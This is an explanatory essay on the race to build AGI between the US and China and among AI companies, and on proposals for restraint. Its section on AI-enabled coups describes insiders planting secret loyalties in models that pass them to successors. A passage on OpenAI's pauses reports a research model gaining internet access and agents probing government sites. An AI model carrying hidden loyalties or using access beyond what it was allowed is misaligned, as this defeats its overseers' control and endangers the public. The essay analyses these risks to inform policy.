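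The difference in spending may also reflect different strategies. Transformer cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who says American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI to work in the physical world. A country with fewer advanced chips and less money is unlikely to win a contest of scale, so it has good reason to emphasise using AI instead. But if Wildeford and Delaney are right that the two countries' AI is only months apart, American companies still have reason to worry.

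China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread gradually through whole economies, rather than with a weapon that one side gets first. The five-year plan's cautious wording fits that view, although it leaves AGI open as a possibility. A Chinese AGI effort could also differ from an American one. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks must be able to interact with the physical world. If Beijing agrees with him, the lack of a central computing programme is weaker evidence of its intentions.

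Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, warns that as the narrative of a race with China becomes more entrenched, American policymakers' view of China's priorities becomes less realistic. Officials who relied on Beijing's published plans could make the opposite mistake and miss a decision to race, since the government would have reason not to announce it.

For now, the clearest race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. The US and Chinese governments compete over AI more generally, but neither has consistently acted as if it were racing to superintelligence. The United States, for example, has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But describing the rivalry as a race can turn it into one. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the US government's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global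 dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. In Washington, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders after he called for international cooperation on AI rules at an event with two Chinese scientists. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of a conflict over Taiwan.

### Seizing power at home

AGI could also help a small group take over its own country. People who try to seize power illegally have always needed others to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need by replacing the soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse. The plotters could be heads of state, military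 officers or the leaders of an AI company.

The three researchers describe three ways this could become possible. Leaders might openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law, and use those systems for jobs in the government or the armed forces. An insider might plant a secret loyalty in a model that seems to serve everyone, and the model might pass it on to the successors it helps to train. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons before anyone else could respond.

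A benevolent mission offers little protection against any of these. A company's leaders still have the power to act against it, and it doesn't bind their successors or an employee who secretly alters a model. Sincere leaders can be dangerous too. If they think that only they can be trusted with AGI, they will see sharing control as irresponsible and may see breaking the law to keep it as their duty. It is better to ask whether a leader could become a dictator than whether they would, as Brockman and Sutskever did when they objected to Musk's control of OpenAI.

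Katzke and Futerman suggest that superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, just as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A model that can refuse orders might fail in a legitimate operation, as the appeals court feared in Anthropic's case, but one that never refuses would also obey a president or general who was overthrowing the constitution. Training models to refuse only illegal orders may not solve this, because people often disagree about what is legal during a coup.

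Davidson and his colleagues also recommend that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. An international race makes both harder, because a project that fears spies will admit fewer inspectors and give fewer institutions access. Fearon concludes that racing for godlike powers would make little sense, since no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

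### How one breakthrough looks to different projects

Suppose a foreign developer announces that its newest system can do the work of its entire research staff. Other projects believe the claim and expect the developer to reach AGI first. Each scores its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, and has three options:

- It can wait and keep testing. The rival then wins, and its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.
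- It can rush. This gives it a 50% chance of overtaking the rival, but its own AGI would have only a 60% chance of being safe.
- It can sabotage the rival, or persuade its government to do so. This has a 50% chance of stopping the rival and leaving time to build an AGI that is 80% safe, but also a 10% chance of starting a war, which counts as a disaster.

If v is how much a project values the rival's safe success, waiting is worth 0.8v, rushing 0.3 + 0.4v, and sabotage 0.36 + 0.36v. The numbers are invented, and only v differs between the projects.

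| Project | v | Wait | Rush | Sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian, trusts the rival's aims | 0.95 | **0.76** | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Commercial, would lose customers but share the benefits | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 | **0.61** |
| Humanitarian, fears a dictatorship | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.42 | **0.47** |
| Military, facing an enemy | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.34 | **0.40** |

The humanitarian project that trusts its rival can treat the announcement as good news. The humanitarian project that fears a dictatorship also wants to help everyone, but it has almost the same reasons for alarm as the military project. The commercial project is nearly indifferent, so a small change in the odds could change its choice.

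Only the military project could carry out the sabotage. A company would probably ask its government to restrict the rival's access to chips or to treat the announcement as a national emergency. A commercial worry could then reach defence officials as a national security warning.

Making sabotage riskier would not lead the military project to wait. If the chance of war rose from 10% to 30%, sabotage would be worth 0.31 to it and rushing would still be worth 0.34, so it would rush instead. If the chance of war stayed at 10% and inspectors established that the rival's AGI was 95% likely to be safe, waiting would narrowly become the commercial project's best choice, at 0.67. The military project and the humanitarian project that fears a dictatorship would still choose sabotage, because they fear what the rival would do with an AGI that worked.

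## Can projects with different goals agree to hold back?

Inspections alone won't reassure a project that distrusts its rival's aims. An agreement to hold back therefore has to reduce either enmity (how much worse a project rates a rival's safe success than its own) or the reward for finishing first, or at least let each side check that the others are complying. Existing proposals differ in which of these they attempt and in how much they need the projects' goals to overlap.

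### Helping a rival

The proposal that depends most on shared goals is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the race model, a promise like this could greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose the leading project is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of a third project, and it assumes that both have an enmity of 0.5. With OpenAI close behind, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it knows that OpenAI will step aside, it has to worry only about the third project, so it can take precautions of 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. This works only if the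 leader believes the promise, because it has no other way to know that OpenAI wishes it well.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter still contained it in June 2026, but OpenAI's April principles do not repeat it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The omission does not cancel the promise. But OpenAI also says in those principles that it will be open about when and why it changes its positions, so it should say so if it has dropped the promise.

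OpenAI used to treat the promise as an important safeguard. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise and the cap on investors' returns as two ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap.

The trigger condition could plausibly be met soon. If Altman and Pachocki are right about how much research AI will be doing by March 2028, a rival at the same stage might have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI by the end of that year. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for assistance, since its stated mission is similar and it scores higher than OpenAI on the AI Safety Index.

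But the promise also applies only if the rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI could nearly always say that it might still finish first. It would also decide for itself whether a rival shared its values. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a Financial Times commentary, Murgia (2026) blames a "deep schism" between OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the race towards more powerful models. OpenAI is least likely to recognise a rival as value-aligned when the two companies distrust each other, which is also when the promise would help most.

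### Pausing alone

A developer can also slow down without waiting for others. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. OpenAI then paused alone, stopping training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months.

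The first was OpenAI's August pause over its Astra model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it was making its research environments more secure, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, since 11 days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. But the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests, because computers that are not training a model can serve customers instead. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

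Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

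The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimate as 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company will know more when it starts training in January.

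The estimate is a good reason not to treat the delay as a slowdown of the whole field, but it doesn't measure everything the delay was for. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the model, and theft would erase the lead that lets a developer be careful. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

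Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous AI more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the group's model, if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effects accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

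A pause by one company doesn't reduce the reward for moving fast, and may increase it for rivals who see a chance to catch up. The pause is mainly useful as evidence that the company would stop if its rivals did. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lack this kind of trust. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training, or whether it had planned to stop anyway. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, could check this, and Anthropic has begun to work with them.

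Amodei hopes that restraint will spread through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few of these messages, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think it will help them get the job. He objects more to Anthropic staying at the front, which he says also encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

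### Rules that companies share

In Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement published in July, employees of the leading companies say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

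In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. They include Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the statement has support among people who could influence their companies' plans. But it asks only for the ability to slow down, so people can sign it even if they disagree about whether to use that ability. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

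Two months later, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies with different stated goals can therefore accept the same procedures. These procedures would make it easier to check what a company is doing, but they don't require anyone to slow down. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

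On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

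In the same essay, OpenAI looks at AI development through commercial, national and human lenses. Through the commercial lens, competition brings progress and choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Through the national lens, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Both are reasons to keep developing AI, while the case for limits depends on the human lens, which is about keeping people in control. One company can therefore hold several of the goals that divide AGI projects, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict.

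A limit on capability also needs a way to measure it. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N pieces of text that actually appear, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity scores are better. A model that gives its two correct answers probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely options each time. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and, in a passage quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. He thought the need for shared standards outweighed that concern.

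Publishing the scores is a step towards verification, but perplexity is a flawed basis for limits. Developers would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how the models split text. The proposed score is measured after pretraining, so it misses skills that developers add later, such as working as an agent. It also doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, because language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still worse at almost everything else.

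Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They say only that this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Amodei, writing on the same day, wants a law that would settle more of these questions.

| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
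| --- | --- | --- |
| Main limit | How capable superintelligence is relative to people | How soon a new model can help to build the next one, and which models a developer may train or release |
| Condition for going further | Proof of enough safeguards | A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones; safety and security that keep pace with capability |
| Who checks | Not stated | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
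| Power to enforce | Not stated | The government could block a model's training, internal use or release |

Amodei's waiting period would directly reduce the reward for rushing. A company that builds a better model first gets much of its advantage from using that model to help build the next one. If every company had to wait before doing this, a small lead would be less likely to grow into a large one. Lifland supports the idea but would prefer a longer wait. His group estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

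Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but he thinks disputes about which ones are too dangerous are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing power more easily than safety, although a cap would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.

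A law could also be too weak, or give companies an excuse to do no more than it requires. Amodei therefore wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

Companies that agreed to slow down without a law could get into legal trouble. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products could be one. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

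Regulators have reason to be suspicious, because companies can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies could ask the US Justice Department for its view before making an agreement. They can also lobby together for a law, which would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

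### Agreements between states

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei uses as an argument against stopping altogether. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown in one country would be enough. He expects that learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If a year or less of extra safety work is enough, however, Amodei's plan could succeed without China's cooperation. The two also disagree about the order of events. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to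 race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

Britain is starting with something less demanding. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
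- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It is also offering to evaluate companies' models and to share its expertise with other countries.

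Both the United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. The second and third guardrails would help states check on each other. None of the four limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it, which will make the compact easier to sign. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and a government could endorse all four guardrails and keep racing.

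OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the day after the company's September pause began, proposes a similar foundation of common measurements, rules for reporting incidents, and a way to link national and international standards, with the United States leading. The United States and China have made a small start on this. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, even if each still hated the idea of the other winning.

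Amodei would pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The controls would preserve the American lead and give American negotiators something to offer. But China could reasonably see an invitation to slow down together as another way to keep it behind.

Some researchers want a treaty that limits AI development itself. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and restrict some research. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check how their owners used them. Restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce than limits on chips, since a researcher can work out a better training method without a data centre.

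A treaty without reliable checks can be worse than none, because a state that keeps its word gives a rival that cheats a chance to win. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to find. Checks on AI would have to be intrusive enough to catch a violator, yet reveal few enough secrets that the governments involved would allow them.

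A joint project would remove the race instead of regulating it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI while a moratorium stopped everyone else. With no competing project, nobody would have to cut safety work to finish first, and the members would share the results. But they would need to trust one very powerful institution, agree on what its AI should value, and make sure no member was running a secret project.

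Governments have failed at a similar plan before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic research, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An American government with a lead in AI would face the same question of who gives up an advantage first. China would have to trust that the controls were not just a way to keep it behind.

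### Sharing the gains

Rivals who cannot agree to slow down might still agree in advance to share what the winner earns. One way is the windfall clause, O'Keefe and colleagues' plan for AI companies to promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Making this promise early costs a company almost nothing, because nobody knows yet which company will win and a windfall still seems unlikely.

Such a clause could work like income tax. Suppose the world economy is worth $100 trillion, and a company owes nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% on profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% on anything above that. If AGI brought it $3 trillion in profit a year, it would give away $9 billion from the middle band and $400 billion from the top one, and keep about $2.6 trillion.

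Sharing on this scale could lower enmity among people who mainly fear that AGI will benefit only a few. If it cut the second project's enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, a leader ahead by 0.2 could raise its precautions from 0.4 to 0.5. But a prize of $2.6 trillion would still give projects a strong reason to hurry. The clause would also do little for the shareholders of a losing company, because the money would go to the public.

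OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns would have done much more than a windfall clause to weaken the motive to hurry. OpenAI said in 2023 that the cap was partly meant to keep it from trying "to capture value without bound" and risking the deployment of something catastrophically dangerous. But the cap did not last, and a windfall clause could be dropped too, since companies would be most tempted to renegotiate it once a windfall looked likely. A binding contract or a tax would be harder to escape.

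Rivals can also share gains by owning part of each other. Google, for example, would profit from its Anthropic shares if Anthropic reached AGI before DeepMind did. Unlike the windfall clause, these stakes reduce how much a company that cares about money loses financially if a rival wins. But they could weaken ordinary competition, and antitrust authorities would have reason to object if all the leading developers held large stakes in one another.

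Neither arrangement would do much to calm a government that fears an enemy's AGI, because that government is worried about power. Euronews reports that Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. For this to work between hostile states, the state that won the race would have to share its most capable systems or give its rivals a say in how it uses them. It would be reluctant to do either, and a rival would have little reason to believe an earlier promise to do so.
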